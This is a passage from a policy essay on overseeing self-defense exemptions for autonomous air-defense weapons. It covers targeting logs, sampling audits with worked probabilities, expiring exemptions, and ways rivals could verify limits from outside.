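The Senate's draft defense bill would require targeting records. A reviewer would need the target's track, the settings at the time of firing, and any recent changes to those settings to test a self-defense label. The log should also contain the orders that sent out the formation's own drones, because sensor data cannot show why they were there. Recording this would barely delay firing, although an enemy who captured the logs could learn how well the sensors work.

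The rule has to specify what goes into the record, as experience with Article 51's duty to report self-defense suggests. Larissa van den Herik (2019), in *Article 51's Reporting Requirement as a Space for Legal Argument and Factfulness*, notes that an early draft required states to keep the Security Council "fully informed", while the final text requires only that they report. The French, Russian and Spanish versions may require no more than a notification. She wants states to explain their uses of force in more detail. She also draws on the lawyer Thomas Franck's argument that second opinions from legitimate institutions can make a vague principle more definite. A reviewer from outside the unit could help define "defense" in the same way, though secrecy would limit what they could publish.

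The reviewer does not have to read every log. Suppose 5 of 100 exempt engagements have false labels, and the reviewer picks 20 at random. The chance that the first false label is outside the sample is 80 in 100. If it is, the chance for the second is 79 in 99, and so on:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The reviewer therefore finds at least one false label about 68 percent of the time. With a sample of 10, that would fall to 42 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take a sample of 45. If the same false labeling happened every month, the reviewer would miss it in all three of a quarter's checks only about 3 percent of the time.

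These figures hold only if the reviewer can recognize any false label from the log. That can be hard because a drone that was only taking pictures may have flown straight at the depot, as an attacker would. If the reviewer recognizes half of the false labels in the sample, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 41 percent.

Finding one false label is also weak evidence of misuse. With the narrower wording and the strict threshold, 3 of about 52 exempt engagements an hour are mistakes, so an honest unit would mislabel roughly 6 percent. At the loose threshold, the share is about 23 percent. The reviewer should therefore count the false labels in the sample. If three or more out of 20 triggered an investigation, a unit with 5 false labels per 100 would be investigated about 5 percent of the time, and a unit with 23 per 100 about 90 percent of the time.

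The unit must not choose which engagements the reviewer sees, and the review should come after the raid. Even then, a crew that expects someone to question every shot may hesitate and let a drone through. The reviewer can reduce this risk by treating isolated errors as mistakes rather than as misuse, and by focusing on changed settings and repeated patterns.

### Making the exemption expire

If an exemption expires every three months, someone has to review it before renewing it. Suppose there is a near miss each month, and after each one headquarters lets the commander increase the zone's radius by 10 percent. By the first renewal, the radius has grown from 5 kilometers to about 6.7. An official who compares this with the original radius can still reverse the expansion fairly easily, whereas after a year the radius would be almost 16 kilometers.

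An exemption that expires unless renewed could end in the middle of an attack because an official forgot to sign a form. Headquarters should get a warning weeks before the expiry date, and if the exemption lapses, the weapons should require a person's approval before each defensive shot. Renewal can also become a formality, because an official who refuses may be blamed for the next drone that gets through. The renewal order should therefore at least include the audit results and both the old and new settings.

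### What an adversary could check

The antenna at Krasnoyarsk was part of a ten-story building that an adversary could photograph, but the formation's zone and time horizon are numbers in a file. Few armies would let a rival inspect the software that controls their air defenses.

An enemy can still count its losses. If the formation destroys 36 batteries in an hour, at least 16 of those strikes went beyond the cap of 20. But headquarters may have approved them, and other units may have fired some of the shots. Publishing the zone would make the enemy's count more useful, but it would also tell the enemy how close its drones can come before the formation can shoot at them freely.

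Logs could help after the fighting. The owning state could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The state could then prove later that nobody had edited the log, without revealing the log's contents at the time. The fingerprint would not prove that the log was accurate to begin with.

Two rivals who want a limit they can verify from outside would have to base it on hardware, as the siting rule did. They could exempt only short-range guns bolted to the installations they protect and count every other autonomous weapon toward the cap. Satellites could see most of these guns, and no software setting would let one hit a battery in a distant valley. The defender would have to give up the long-range interceptors that stop fast missiles early or count them toward the cap. An army with the right mounts in storage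 could also move a fixed gun within hours, as the artillery experts found in 1932.
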